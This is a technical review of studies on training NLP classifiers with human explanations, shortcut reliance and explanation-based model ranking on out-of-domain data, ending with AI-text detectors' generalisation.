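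Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) provide more solid evidence in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, because they averaged over 25 runs and added an important control. They trained BERT on about 550,000 sentence pairs from SNLI, where annotators had highlighted words and written an explanation for each label. They added a loss term to train three attention heads in the top layer to focus on the words in these explanations. Accuracy rose from 89.8% to 90.2% on held-out pairs, from 72.3% to 73.2% on MultiNLI, which covers more varied kinds of writing, and from 56.8% to 58.4% on HANS, where the second sentence in each pair reuses words from the first. Accuracy hardly changed on pairs written to fool classifiers (31.8% and 31.4%).

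For the control, Stacey and colleagues shuffled the targets within each sentence, so that the loss rewarded attention to arbitrary words. These networks did about a point worse on MultiNLI than networks with no extra loss, so the improvement depended on which words the loss rewarded. Shuffling preserved the division of attention between the two sentences, so the benefit did not come merely from directing more attention to the first sentence, which tends to get too little from BERT in this task. With the real targets, the share of attention on nouns rose from 28% to 44%, and that on punctuation fell from 14% to 8%. They attribute the better accuracy to this shift towards words that people consider important.

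Most earlier attempts to train such models on human explanations had not improved accuracy on new data. Stacey and colleagues rebuilt one of these systems, which writes its own explanations before choosing a label. Its accuracy was 1.0 point higher than BERT's on held-out data but 0.9 points lower on MultiNLI.

*REFER* (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023) also reports better accuracy on new data, but its comparison of the same system with and without explanation regularisation gives little support for this. The system picks out words and then predicts a label from them. With regularisation, the overlap between these words and human rationales on held-out pairs rose from 0.25 to 0.79 (1 is perfect), and the words did better on the usual tests of faithfulness. Yet accuracy fell slightly, from 74.7% to 74.1% on MultiNLI and from 67.1% to 66.1% on HANS. It rose only on a set of 50 pairs, from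 76% to 78%, which is one more correct answer.

### Whether the rewarded classifiers rely on those words

A network can lower the explanation loss without changing what it relies on. BigBird, the language model that Joshi, Chan and colleagues used, represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, and each of its layers adds information from other words to that vector. Attention weights set how much comes from each word. In the top layer, a special token collects the information that determines the label, and its attention weights often serve as word scores. But by then the vector at the position of "delightful" contains information from the rest of the sentence. If a lower layer has copied information about a director's name to that position, the network can put all its top-layer attention on "delightful" and still base its answer on the name.

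In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2025) tested whether something like this happens. They trained BigBird on 6,920 film-review sentences, with 15 runs for each kind of training. The explanation loss used top-layer attention in some runs and gradient times input or attention rollout in others. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers to estimate how much of each original word reaches the top layer.

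They then explained the trained networks with methods not used in training. One of these, DecompX, follows each word's contribution through all the components of the network. It can stop at the final vector or continue through the classification head, which turns that vector into a label.

The usual training procedure balances the two losses, and the classification loss can win. Ferreira and colleagues therefore also trained networks with a strict limit on the explanation loss:

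$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{explanation}}(\theta)\le b .$$

Here θ is the network's parameters. The researchers set *b* close to the lowest explanation loss that networks reached when trained on that loss alone. The next table shows how plausible the explanations of held-out sentences were. Each figure is the chance, in per cent, that a random word from the human rationale outscores a random word outside it, so random scores would give 50.

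| Training | Measured by attention | Measured by rollout | Measured by DecompX | Measured by DecompX with classification head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.6 | 27.9 | 57.5 | 58.5 |
| Attention in the loss | 78.6 | 27.9 | 57.8 | 58.4 |
| Rollout in the loss | 37.0 | 28.7 | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Attention, strict limit | 87.6 | 28.2 | 56.8 | 57.6 |
| Rollout, strict limit | 63.2 | 89.1 | 81.3 | 76.9 |

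Rewarding attention to the right words raised plausibility from 35.6 to 78.6 when plausibility was also measured from attention. It barely changed when measured with DecompX, an independent method. The researchers also measured plausibility layer by layer and found an effect only in the top layer, as would be expected if training had reduced the loss by changing that layer and left earlier processing unchanged. They describe this as "hacking" the explanation loss. Plausibility did rise slightly, from 59.0 to 64.5, when measured with ALTI, another independent method, so attention guidance may have had some real effect on which words the networks used.

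The networks still did better on new data. The table gives macro F1, in per cent, for the same five kinds of training.

| Training | Held-out sentences | Long film reviews | Yelp | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 83.9 |
| Attention in the loss | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
| Rollout in the loss | 94.1 | 92.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 | 84.2 |
| Attention, strict limit | 94.5 | 90.6 | 94.5 | 90.7 | 83.4 |
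| Rollout, strict limit | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 81.4 |

In the third row, putting rollout in the loss without a strict limit barely changed plausibility by any measure in the table, including rollout itself. Average F1 still rose on all four new sources, by about as much as it did with attention, so an increase in plausibility can't explain this improvement.

The extra loss may help partly by preventing some bad runs. On long film reviews, the standard deviation across runs fell from 4.4 points to 2.4 with attention in the loss, and Ferreira and colleagues note that poorly performing runs account for much of the difference in averages. Chance may also have contributed, because with 15 runs of each kind and this much variation, the rise from 91.0 to 93.1 is only about 1.6 standard errors. The gain on Yelp is smaller but less likely to be due to chance, at about 2.4 standard errors.

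The strict limit on rollout did make the networks rely more on the human rationales. DecompX plausibility rose from 57.5 to 81.3, and plausibility also rose under the other explanation methods. But F1 fell by roughly 1.5 to 2.5 points on all four new sources. A strict limit on gradient times input lowered F1 more, from 91.0 to 75.8 on long film reviews, although training with it was unstable and only about one run in three achieved both a low classification loss and a low explanation loss.

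These results count against the idea that relying more on sensible words improves accuracy on new data. They don't quite refute the strong claim, which concerns classifiers with equal held-out accuracy. The strict limit on rollout lowered held-out F1 by 3.3 points and lowered F1 on every new source by less. These networks therefore kept a larger share of their held-out F1 on the new sources, but their scores were lower everywhere. The comparison can't show how a network with the same rationales and a held-out F1 of 94 would have done on the new sources.

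The strict limit is also a crude way to make a network sensible. The target gives every marked word the same weight and every unmarked word none, even though a competent reader may need an unmarked word such as "but" to interpret the marked words around it. A human reviewer would probably accept many explanations that are far from this target.

The improvement in plausibility also shrank on new text. Ferreira and colleagues annotated 50 Yelp reviews by correcting rationales that a language model suggested. Measured with DecompX, plausibility on these reviews was 67.9 for the networks with the strict limit on rollout and 60.3 for ordinary networks, a difference of 7.6 points. On held-out sentences, the difference was 23.8 points. A developer who saw the explanations of held-out sentences would have greatly overestimated how much the networks relied on sensible words in Yelp reviews.

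### Whether more plausible runs did better

If the strong claim is useful, plausibility should help a developer rank several trained networks by how well they will do on a new source when held-out scores don't. Ferreira and colleagues measured each run's plausibility on held-out sentences, using DecompX with the classification head, and found no clear correlation with the run's F1 on long film reviews. Other combinations of training, explanation method and test set gave similar results. Held-out F1 did not predict accuracy on the new sources either.

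They also tried a more generous test, measuring plausibility on the new texts themselves. Plausibility on the long film reviews and the 50 Yelp reviews did not predict F1 on those collections. A developer could run this test by having people mark rationales in a few texts from the new source, though they could easily label the texts at the same time.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing the strong claim directly. One weakness is that networks from the same kind of training had about equally plausible explanations. Among ordinary runs, the standard deviation of DecompX plausibility was only 1.6 points, so a modest correlation would have been hard to detect. The narrow range is also a problem for developers, because networks with almost equally plausible explanations differed a good deal in accuracy on long film reviews.

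Second, the measurements on new texts used gradient times input, because DecompX needed too much memory or time for long reviews. In the planted-cue experiments of Bastings and colleagues, gradient times input found fewer than half of the cue tokens in BERT, a model closely related to BigBird. Plausibility measured this way may therefore indicate little about which words the networks used. A reviewer using the same method would have the same problem, but the result does not rule out a correlation between plausibility and accuracy on new data when the explanations come from a more faithful method.

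The experiments also cover only sentiment analysis and one pretrained model. Ferreira and colleagues think other tasks are unlikely to give different results, but the study of sentence pairs by Stacey and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this. Their guidance acted only on the top layer, yet the share of attention on the first sentence rose from 31% to 55% in the layer below. This suggests that guidance can affect earlier processing in some tasks, though it does not prove that the network used different words, because attention is a poor guide to what a network relies on. The shuffled control shows that the choice of rewarded words affected accuracy.

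### Penalising words that a classifier should not need

Human rationales are supposed to cover everything that justifies a label. It is often easier to name a few words that a classifier should not treat as evidence by themselves, and researchers have used the same kind of extra loss to discourage classifiers from relying on them.

Hate-speech classifiers tend to react to the names of groups, such as "muslim" and "gay", in almost any context. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, found this problem by looking at word scores. They trained a linear model on posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech, and picked 25 group names from its strongest features. They then trained BERT with the loss

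$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}}+\alpha\sum_{w\in x\cap S}\phi(w)^2,$$

where *S* is the list of group names, *x* the text and φ(*w*) the importance of the word *w*. To calculate the importance, a program masks the word and records how much the output changes, then averages this over different versions of the surrounding words, which a language model supplies. The penalty therefore falls mainly on the effect of the name itself. The classifier can still respond to a name in combination with a hostile context.

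To test on new data, Kennedy and colleagues collected 12,500 *New York Times* articles containing the names and assumed none was hate speech. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Training | F1 on held-out Gab posts | Accuracy on news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9 | 77.8% |
| Group names deleted from all texts | 63.4 | 89.8% |
| Weak penalty (α = 0.1) | 69.5 | 83.2% |
| Strong penalty (α = 1) | 66.7 | 90.1% |

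The strong penalty reduced false alarms on news articles from 22% to 10% and lowered held-out F1 by 1.2 points. Deleting the names reduced false alarms by about the same amount but lowered F1 by 4.5 points, because the classifier missed more real hate speech. The effects were similar but smaller with training data from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, with accuracy on news articles rising from 92.3% to 95.4%.

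The news articles test only for false positives, since a classifier that never labelled anything as hate speech would get 100% of them right. The experiment therefore does not show how well the penalised classifiers detect hate speech outside the forums they were trained on. Every article also contained at least one of the penalised words, so the test measures how well the penalty fixed a known fault rather than accuracy on news in general.

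After the repair, many of the words that gained importance make sense, such as "poisoned" and "blamed". But "alive", "ought" and "stayed" also entered the 20 highest-scoring words, with "stayed" climbing 5,606 places. A reviewer who judged the penalised classifier by this list would have found new reasons for concern, although penalised classifiers raised far fewer false alarms on the news articles. The odd words might be harmless, or they might be new shortcuts that testing on the articles did not reveal.

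Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, tried to make such penalties harder for a network to evade. An older method penalises the gradient of the output with respect to features that people have marked as irrelevant:

$$\lambda\,\bigl\lVert m\odot\nabla_x f(x)\bigr\rVert^2$$

The mask *m* is 1 for irrelevant features and 0 for relevant ones, and ⊙ multiplies them one by one with the gradient. In a strongly curved function, the gradient can be close to zero at a training example and large a short distance away, so a network may satisfy the penalty and still react when the irrelevant feature changes. The new method searches nearby inputs for the largest gradient and penalises that:

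$$\lambda\max_{\lVert\xi\rVert<\epsilon}\bigl\lVert m\odot\nabla_x f(x+m\odot\xi)\bigr\rVert$$

Here ξ is a change of size less than ε, and the mask limits it to the irrelevant features. Words can't change by small amounts, so for text the program replaces marked words with others from a list of spurious words and keeps the replacements that produce the largest gradient.

The test with text used BERT and IMDB film reviews. Ghitu and colleagues put "spielberg" at the start of every positive training review and "jonah" at the start of every negative one. In the test reviews, they inserted one of the two names at random. Ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 50.0%, no better than guessing. The older penalty raised it to 71.4%, and the best version of the new penalty raised it to 86.8%.

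These gains depended on knowing which words to penalise. Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge that when a data set contains several shortcuts, reducing reliance on some can increase reliance on the others. In their experiments with images, the most harmful marking errors were masks that were too large and covered relevant parts of the picture. A reviewer who marks every slightly odd word as irrelevant could harm a text classifier in a similar way.

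These penalties rely on the weak claim. A person only has to recognise that a group name or a director's name is not a reason for the label, without judging whether all the other words are good reasons. That may be why the results are clearer than those for human rationales. However, in both studies the researchers chose test data that would expose the fault they had set out to correct.

### Faithfulness scores on unfamiliar text

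Measuring plausibility requires human rationales, but the usual tests of faithfulness need no annotation. A developer can therefore run them on unlabelled texts from the new source, and might hope that high scores suggest the classifier is accurate on those texts. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022) examined how a change of source affects these scores.

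Chrysostomou and Aletras used two measures, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and averaged each over the top-scoring 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. Sufficiency is high if the top-scoring words alone preserve the classifier's confidence in its answer. Comprehensiveness is high if removing those words lowers that confidence. Both are expressed as a fraction of the confidence that the full text adds over an empty text. Suppose the classifier's confidence is 0.9 for the full text, 0.8 for the top-scoring words alone, 0.7 for the text without them and 0.5 for an empty text. The full text adds 0.4 over the empty one. The top-scoring words alone preserve 0.3 of that, so sufficiency is 0.75. Removing them loses 0.2 of it, so comprehensiveness is 0.5.

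They expected explanations to be less faithful on new sources, but in many cases the faithfulness scores went up. The table shows sufficiency for a BERT classifier trained on Yelp reviews. "Scaled attention" multiplies attention weights by their gradients.

| Test data | F1 | Random scores | Integrated gradients | Scaled attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (held-out) | 96.9 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
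| Film-review sentences | 86.8 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| IMDB film reviews | 88.6 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.34 |

On film-review sentences, the classifier's F1 fell by ten points while sufficiency rose for every method in the table. It rose most for the random scores, from 0.23 to 0.41. Random scores don't depend on the classifier, so this rise must come from how the classifier responds to incomplete texts from this source. Chrysostomou and Aletras call such increases misleading and advise researchers to report a random baseline and to trust an explanation method only if it beats that baseline.

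When the scores are corrected as advised, scaled attention's advantage over random scores falls from 0.09 on Yelp to 0.04 on film-review sentences, although its raw score rises. On IMDB the advantage is 0.16, although F1 is eight points lower than on Yelp. In this example, even the corrected score does not track accuracy. Integrated gradients did no better than random scores on the film-review sentences. For a classifier trained on reviews of musical instruments and tested on groceries, removing random words lowered confidence more than removing the words attention ranked highest.

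Scaled attention beat the random baseline and the other methods on every new source. This is some reason to prefer it for explaining predictions on unfamiliar text, at least for BERT.

Some classifiers avoid the problem of faithfulness by first selecting a few words and then predicting the label from those alone, so their highlights show exactly which words the final step used. Chrysostomou and Aletras found that such classifiers often did about as well on new sources as similar ones that used the full text. But one trained on Yelp reviews fell from an F1 of 92.4 on held-out reviews to 73.3 on IMDB, while the full-text version fell from 96.0 to 84.5. The classifier kept fewer than 5% of the words on IMDB, so a reviewer could easily have read all of them, but could not have known from them, without labels, that F1 had dropped by 19 points.

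## Explanations compared with ten labelled examples from the new domain

A developer's choice between classifiers with equal held-out scores can matter a great deal. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out sentence pairs. But when they had to recognise, for example, that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", their scores ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

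Ferreira and colleagues found that the general plausibility of explanations did not help with this kind of choice between sentiment classifiers. A measure aimed at one suspected fault might do better. The obvious alternative is to label a few texts from the new source and count each classifier's errors. Singhal, Forristal and colleagues (2023) compared the two approaches, using ten texts at a time, in *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples*.

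### Two test sets built around known shortcuts

Singhal and colleagues took their new data from HANS and PAWS, whose creators designed them to expose particular shortcuts. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built HANS, the set of pairs on which BERT seemed to treat shared words as proof that one sentence follows from another. MultiNLI's training data encourage this rule of thumb, with 2,158 pairs that fit it and only 261 that contradict it. HANS contains 10,000 pairs for each of three versions of the rule, and each version gives the wrong answer for half of its pairs. Singhal and colleagues used two of them:

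- **Subsequence:** the second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first. "The doctor near the actor danced" contains "the actor danced" but does not imply it.
- **Constituent:** the second sentence is a complete grammatical unit within the first. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" contains "the artist slept" but does not imply it.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen found the same fault in three older networks as in BERT. All four mostly scored below 10% on examples where the rule fails.

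*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) covers a related task, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. A program swapped words within real sentences to produce pairs such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?", and five people then judged each pair. BERT, trained on pairs of questions from the website Quora, was right on over 90% of ordinary Quora pairs but on only 33% of the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. About 31% of those PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so calling every pair a paraphrase would have done almost as well.

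### From word scores to a ranking

One HANS pair tests whether "The manager knew the athlete mentioned the actor" implies "The manager knew the athlete". It does not, because the manager may know what the athlete said without knowing the athlete. A classifier that follows the subsequence rule will answer "yes" because of the words the two sentences share.

Singhal and colleagues measured reliance on the rule by adding up the scores of the shared words. The totals for three classifiers were 0.31, 0.253 and −0.04. This suggests that the first relies on the rule most and the third least, so the third should do best on HANS and the first worst, which was their actual order. Labelling this one pair would have given less information, because only the third classifier answered correctly, leaving the other two tied.

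To compare classifiers on several texts, Singhal and colleagues averaged the measure:

$$F(M)=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t} f\bigl(x_j,\phi_M(x_j)\bigr)$$

Here *M* is the classifier, *x*ⱼ is one of *t* texts, φ gives the word scores, and *f* turns them into a single number, such as the total for the shared words. The classifier with the higher average should be less accurate on the new data. The calculation needs texts from the new source but no labels.

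The researchers gave RoBERTa varying amounts of training on HANS or PAWS examples to produce classifiers whose accuracy on the new data differed. Accuracy on PAWS ranged from 35.0% to 90.8%. They then drew ten texts at random 400 to 500 times, and each time checked whether a method ranked each pair of classifiers in the same order as their accuracy on the full test set.

### Classifiers that differ only in training

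The table shows how often each method ranked a pair correctly. Guessing would give 50%. The tailored measures target the shortcut that each test set exposes. For PAWS, the measure is the average score of the swapped words. For the subsequence pairs, it compares the scores of the shared words in the two sentences. For the constituent pairs, it uses the scores of words such as "if" and "unless". The generic measures compare the two sentences without targeting a particular shortcut.

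| Ranking method | PAWS | HANS, subsequence | HANS, constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ten labelled examples | 88.7% | 90.6% | 81.6% |
| Tailored measure, SHAP scores | 91.4% | 91.3% | 87.1% |
| Tailored measure, LIME scores | 98.2% | 88.5% | 79.4% |
| Tailored measure, integrated gradients | 85.6% | 85.8% | 79.2% |
| Generic: difference between highest SHAP scores | 65.9% | 69.2% | 50.6% |
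| Generic: difference between total SHAP scores | 56.6% | 60.0% | 75.2% |
| Generic: SHAP score of the marker between sentences | 74.3% | 50.4% | 55.6% |

With SHAP, the tailored measures beat ten labelled examples on all three test sets, although the difference on the subsequence pairs was less than one point. Word scores can therefore provide information about accuracy on new data that a small labelled sample does not.

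The tailored measure's advantage over labels depended on the explanation method. With LIME, it was much better on PAWS but slightly worse on both sets of HANS pairs. With integrated gradients, it was worse on all three. Singhal and colleagues focused on SHAP because it had performed best in these experiments, but a developer with ten unlabelled texts would have no such results for choosing a method.

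The choice of measure mattered even more. The shared-words measure ranked 91.3% of pairs correctly on the subsequence test but only 68.6% on the constituent test, although both tests concern sentences that reuse words. On PAWS, a second tailored measure, which compared the highest-scoring swapped word in each sentence instead of averaging, managed only 76.2%. Knowing the shortcut was therefore not enough to guarantee a good measure. (The classifiers' own confidence was a terrible guide on PAWS. Ranking by it gave the right order only 9.2% of the time, so the more confident classifier was nearly always the worse one.)

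Labels did worst on the constituent pairs, where several classifiers were nearly tied. The RoBERTa models' accuracies included 57.8%, 58.7% and 62.5%, and ten examples can rarely separate scores that close. Singhal and colleagues found the same weakness on artificial sentences. During training, the word "the" and a grammatical feature, such as an irregular past tense, had both marked the positive class. For two classifiers with true accuracies of 95% and 98%, a tailored measure always ranked them correctly, while ten labels did so 58% of the time. Across all the classifiers in that test, the gap was much smaller, at 92.8% for the measure with LIME and 90.9% for labels.

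### Classifiers of different kinds

Developers often choose between different pretrained models, as well as between differently trained copies of one model, so Singhal and colleagues compared two versions of RoBERTa with ELECTRA and DeBERTa. The next table gives the share of correct rankings on PAWS using SHAP scores, with the classifiers' true accuracies in brackets.

| Pair | Ten labels | Average for swapped words | Difference between totals | Shared words |
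|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker RoBERTa (69.7%) and ELECTRA (80.5%) | 77.4% | 93.4% | 99.8% | 0% |
| Weaker RoBERTa (69.7%) and DeBERTa (71.8%) | 54.6% | 93.4% | 100% | 0% |
| Stronger RoBERTa (82.9%) and ELECTRA (80.5%) | 55.2% | 65.0% | 0% | 99.6% |
| Stronger RoBERTa (82.9%) and DeBERTa (71.8%) | 67.2% | 47.6% | 0% | 99.6% |
| ELECTRA (80.5%) and DeBERTa (71.8%) | 64.4% | 17.0% | 88.0% | 15.0% |

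The difference between totals nearly always ranked both RoBERTa models below the other two, which was right for the weaker one but wrong for the stronger one. The shared-words measure did the opposite, ranking both above the other two. Both measures evidently reflected something the RoBERTa models have in common, regardless of how well they handle swapped words. Even the measure tailored to PAWS usually ranked DeBERTa above ELECTRA, although ELECTRA was almost nine points more accurate.

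A developer could easily mistake this consistency for reliability. If a measure ranks the wrong classifier higher on every sample of ten texts, more texts of the same kind would only repeat the error. Labels gave less decisive results here, but they pointed to the better classifier in all five comparisons. Their errors came from chance, so a larger sample would reduce them.

Two generic measures ranked different kinds of model correctly about 83% of the time on average across PAWS and the two HANS tests, compared with 61% for labels. But each test included only three pairs of classifiers, and Singhal and colleagues note that a measure can easily do well by luck with so few. They estimate that guessing which model is best and sticking to the guess would score 72%.

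### What the developer has to know already

The tailored measures worked under favourable conditions. The researchers knew which rule would fail on the new data and which words would reveal it, and they had texts in which following the rule led to a wrong answer. For the artificial sentences, they call this knowledge "a generous assumption". Without it, a developer would have to use the generic measures, which did much worse than ten labelled examples whenever the classifiers differed only in training.

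A developer who can describe a faulty rule precisely may not need explanations to test for it. For HANS, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen wrote sentence templates that each yielded 1,000 pairs whose labels followed from the template's grammar. Word scores are more useful when the developer suspects a rule but cannot easily produce examples with known labels.

Ten labels are also a very weak baseline. Suppose two classifiers are right on 80% and 70% of texts from the new source, and their errors are independent. A developer who compares them on ten labelled texts, and settles ties with a coin toss, will choose the better one about 69% of the time. With 100 texts, this rises to about 95%. Labelling 90 more short texts may take an afternoon, and it doesn't require a theory about what is wrong with the classifiers, as designing a better measure would.

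Unlabelled texts can help here without any explanations. Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, combined 20, 50 or 100 labelled examples with 1,000 unlabelled ones. Their method learns from the labelled examples which patterns of predicted probabilities across several classifiers go with which label, then estimates the missing labels and scores every classifier against them. In tests that included toxic comments, news articles and MultiNLI, its performance estimates had on average about a fifth of the error of estimates from the labelled examples alone. The labelled and unlabelled texts must come from the same source, so a developer would still need some labels from the new domain.

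### Predicting which answers are wrong

Explanations might also help a developer who has already chosen a classifier decide which of its answers on the new data to distrust. In *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, Ye and Durrett (2021) trained a second program, a calibrator, to predict whether a model's answer was correct. They assumed the developer could query the model but not retrain it, as with many paid services.

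Their method groups words by properties, such as being a proper noun in the question or appearing in both sentences, and adds up the scores in each group:

$$F(v,x,\phi)=\sum_{i:\,v\in V(x_i)}\phi_i$$

Here *V*(*x*ᵢ) is the set of properties of word *i*, and φᵢ is the word's score from LIME or SHAP. The calibrator is a random forest trained on 500 labelled examples from the new source to learn which totals tend to accompany wrong answers. To measure how much the explanations added, Ye and Durrett compared it with a calibrator that had the same information about the words but not their scores.

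The largest gain was on questions about Wikipedia passages to which other researchers had added a misleading sentence. The model had been trained on SQuAD, which has similar questions but no added sentences. LIME scores raised the calibrator's accuracy from 63.6% to 70.3%. When the model answered only the quarter of questions that the calibrator rated most likely to be answered correctly, its F1 was 92.3 with the scores and 82.9 without them. On the other four new sources, the scores raised the calibrator's accuracy by 0.8 to 1.8 points.

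This is evidence that explanations contain information about errors on new data, although the result did not depend on anyone finding the explanations sensible. The calibrator learned from labels which patterns mattered, and what it learned did not always transfer. TriviaQA and HotpotQA are two other collections of questions, and a calibrator trained on either one did better than the model's own confidence when applied to the other. A calibrator trained on the questions with misleading sentences did worse than the model's own confidence on both collections.

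The same 500 labels can also be more useful as training data. On two sentence-pair tasks, the original classifier's accuracy was 50.5% and about 57%. The calibrator with LIME raised it to 75.0% and 73.6%, which was possible because, with only two labels, predicting that an answer is wrong also gives the right one. Retraining the classifier on the 500 examples raised accuracy to 80.7% and 79.1%. For question answering, retraining did better on two of the three new sources and slightly worse on the third. Developers who can change their model therefore have less reason to use explanations this way.

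### Whether tests on new data reveal shortcuts

Labelled examples from another source show how accurate a classifier is on that source, but they may not show why. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, tested whether accuracy on new data shows which models rely least on shortcuts. They ranked ten SQuAD-trained question-answering models by their accuracy on five other datasets.

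They also ranked the models by their reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question. For each shortcut, they divided SQuAD's held-out questions into those the shortcut could solve and those it could not, and measured how much lower each model's accuracy was on the second group. *Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method, which repeatedly resamples both groups so that chance differences do not count as reliance.

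The table shows how well the two kinds of ranking agreed. Kendall's correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The last column converts the correlation into the approximate share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, ignoring ties.

| Questions used to measure accuracy | Correlation with low reliance on shortcuts | Pairs in the same order |
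|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 91% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 88% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 88% |
| SQuAD (held-out) | 0.70 | 85% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 63% |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | 55% |

(For TriviaQA, Štefánik and colleagues also give a figure of 0.87 elsewhere in the paper.)

Three of the new collections were slightly better guides than held-out accuracy, and two were much worse. A developer who chose the most accurate model on Natural Questions would have picked a version of T5. Its accuracy fell by an average of 4.65% when the shortcuts did not work, compared with 3.61% for the model least reliant on shortcuts.

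One reason may be that different collections reward the same shortcuts. When Štefánik and colleagues trained a model on TriviaQA, its accuracy fell by 15.28% on SQuAD questions that the shortcuts could not solve, compared with 3.17% for a model trained on SQuAD. As with Verma's later ISOT articles, a shared shortcut does not lower accuracy on the new data and may even raise it. Mikula and colleagues found that methods for removing shortcuts often made a model rely on them less but lowered its accuracy on new collections. Some models became more accurate on new collections as they relied more on shortcuts.

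These results weaken the case for using one convenient benchmark as a proxy for every other source. They matter less to a developer who labels texts from the source where people will use the classifier. If a shortcut works there, relying on it does no harm until the source changes. The study covers only ten models and five known shortcuts, and a model can fail on Natural Questions for reasons unrelated to these shortcuts. Štefánik and colleagues did not test whether word-level explanations would have ranked the models better.

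Success on one new source also does not guarantee success on the next. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) trained language models on one collection of sentence pairs and tested them on seven others, including HANS and PAWS. After training on SNLI, the largest OPT model they used was right on 86.0% of MultiNLI pairs and 49.7% of PAWS pairs, where guessing would give 50%. They also tracked models through training to see whether exceeding the accuracy expected from held-out data on one collection went with exceeding it on another. For the same two collections, it sometimes did for one model but not for another. A developer who plans to use a classifier on several sources therefore needs labelled texts from each.

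## Detectors of AI-written text outside their training data

A detector of AI-written text is a classifier that labels texts "human" or "AI". Developers train it on texts whose origin they know, but people use it on essays and articles from other sources, and on the output of language models that came out after its training. A teacher who trusts a detector may wrongly accuse a student of cheating. Few people know exactly how AI prose differs from human prose, so the cues a detector uses can sound reasonable. Two studies from 2026 tested detectors on new sources and then used SHAP, the method based on Shapley values, to find out what the detectors had relied on.

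### Detectors that measure style

Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, built detectors from measurements of whole documents, such as the number of paragraphs, the share of pronouns and the complexity of sentences. They selected the 30 most useful of 38 measurements for each of two benchmarks, PAN CLEF (essays, news and fiction) and COLING (at least 12 kinds of writing). They trained four standard classifiers on each benchmark and tested them on both. The table gives F1 for the AI class.

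| Classifier | Trained on PAN, tested on PAN | Trained on PAN, tested on COLING | Trained on COLING, tested on COLING | Trained on COLING, tested on PAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.973 | 0.766 | 0.768 | 0.781 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.969 | 0.672 | 0.785 | 0.786 |
| Random forest | 0.958 | 0.749 | 0.803 | 0.800 |
| Logistic regression | 0.955 | 0.765 | 0.755 | 0.828 |

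The best detector trained on PAN scored 0.9734 on PAN, and the best trained on COLING scored 0.8025 on COLING. The PAN detectors scored 19 to 30 points lower on COLING than on PAN, while the COLING detectors scored about the same or higher on PAN.

These F1 scores overstate how good the detectors are. In an analysis of 10,000 COLING test texts, the random forest flagged 6,141 of the 6,280 AI-written texts, but also 2,753 of the 3,720 human ones (74%). A program that called every text AI-written would get an F1 of about 0.77 on these texts and about 0.78 on PAN. By that standard, none of the PAN detectors was useful on COLING, and most of the COLING detectors were already weak on COLING, so they had little accuracy to lose when tested on PAN.

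Pudasaini and colleagues also tested the best detector from each benchmark on texts from newer language models. The PAN detector missed 23.3% of texts by GPT-5.2 but only 0.4% of those by Gemini 3 Pro. The COLING detector missed 3.4% of the GPT-5.2 texts and 18.4% of the Gemini 3 Pro texts. Both missed few texts by DeepSeek V3.2 (0.8% for PAN and 3.5% for COLING). Because all of these texts were AI-written, the test couldn't measure false alarms, and a low miss rate is little evidence of accuracy if a detector also flags most human writing.

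SHAP ranked the measurements very differently for the two benchmarks. The most important measurement for PAN was part-of-speech diversity, which is high if a text uses nouns, verbs and other kinds of word in fairly equal amounts. For COLING, the top two were the number of paragraphs and the gzip ratio, which measures how far a compression program can shrink the text. Pudasaini and colleagues conclude that the detectors learned patterns specific to each benchmark rather than general signs of machine authorship.

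The difference in rankings is weaker evidence for this than it may seem. Both sets of 30 measurements came from the same 38, so they must share at least 22, and only the top of the two lists differs. Correlated measurements can also swap places when a developer retrains a model. On a third collection, Ghostbuster, the best of the four PAN classifiers had an average F1 of 0.640 alone, while all four combined reached 0.946. If the classifiers had learned only the quirks of PAN, combining them should not have helped this much.

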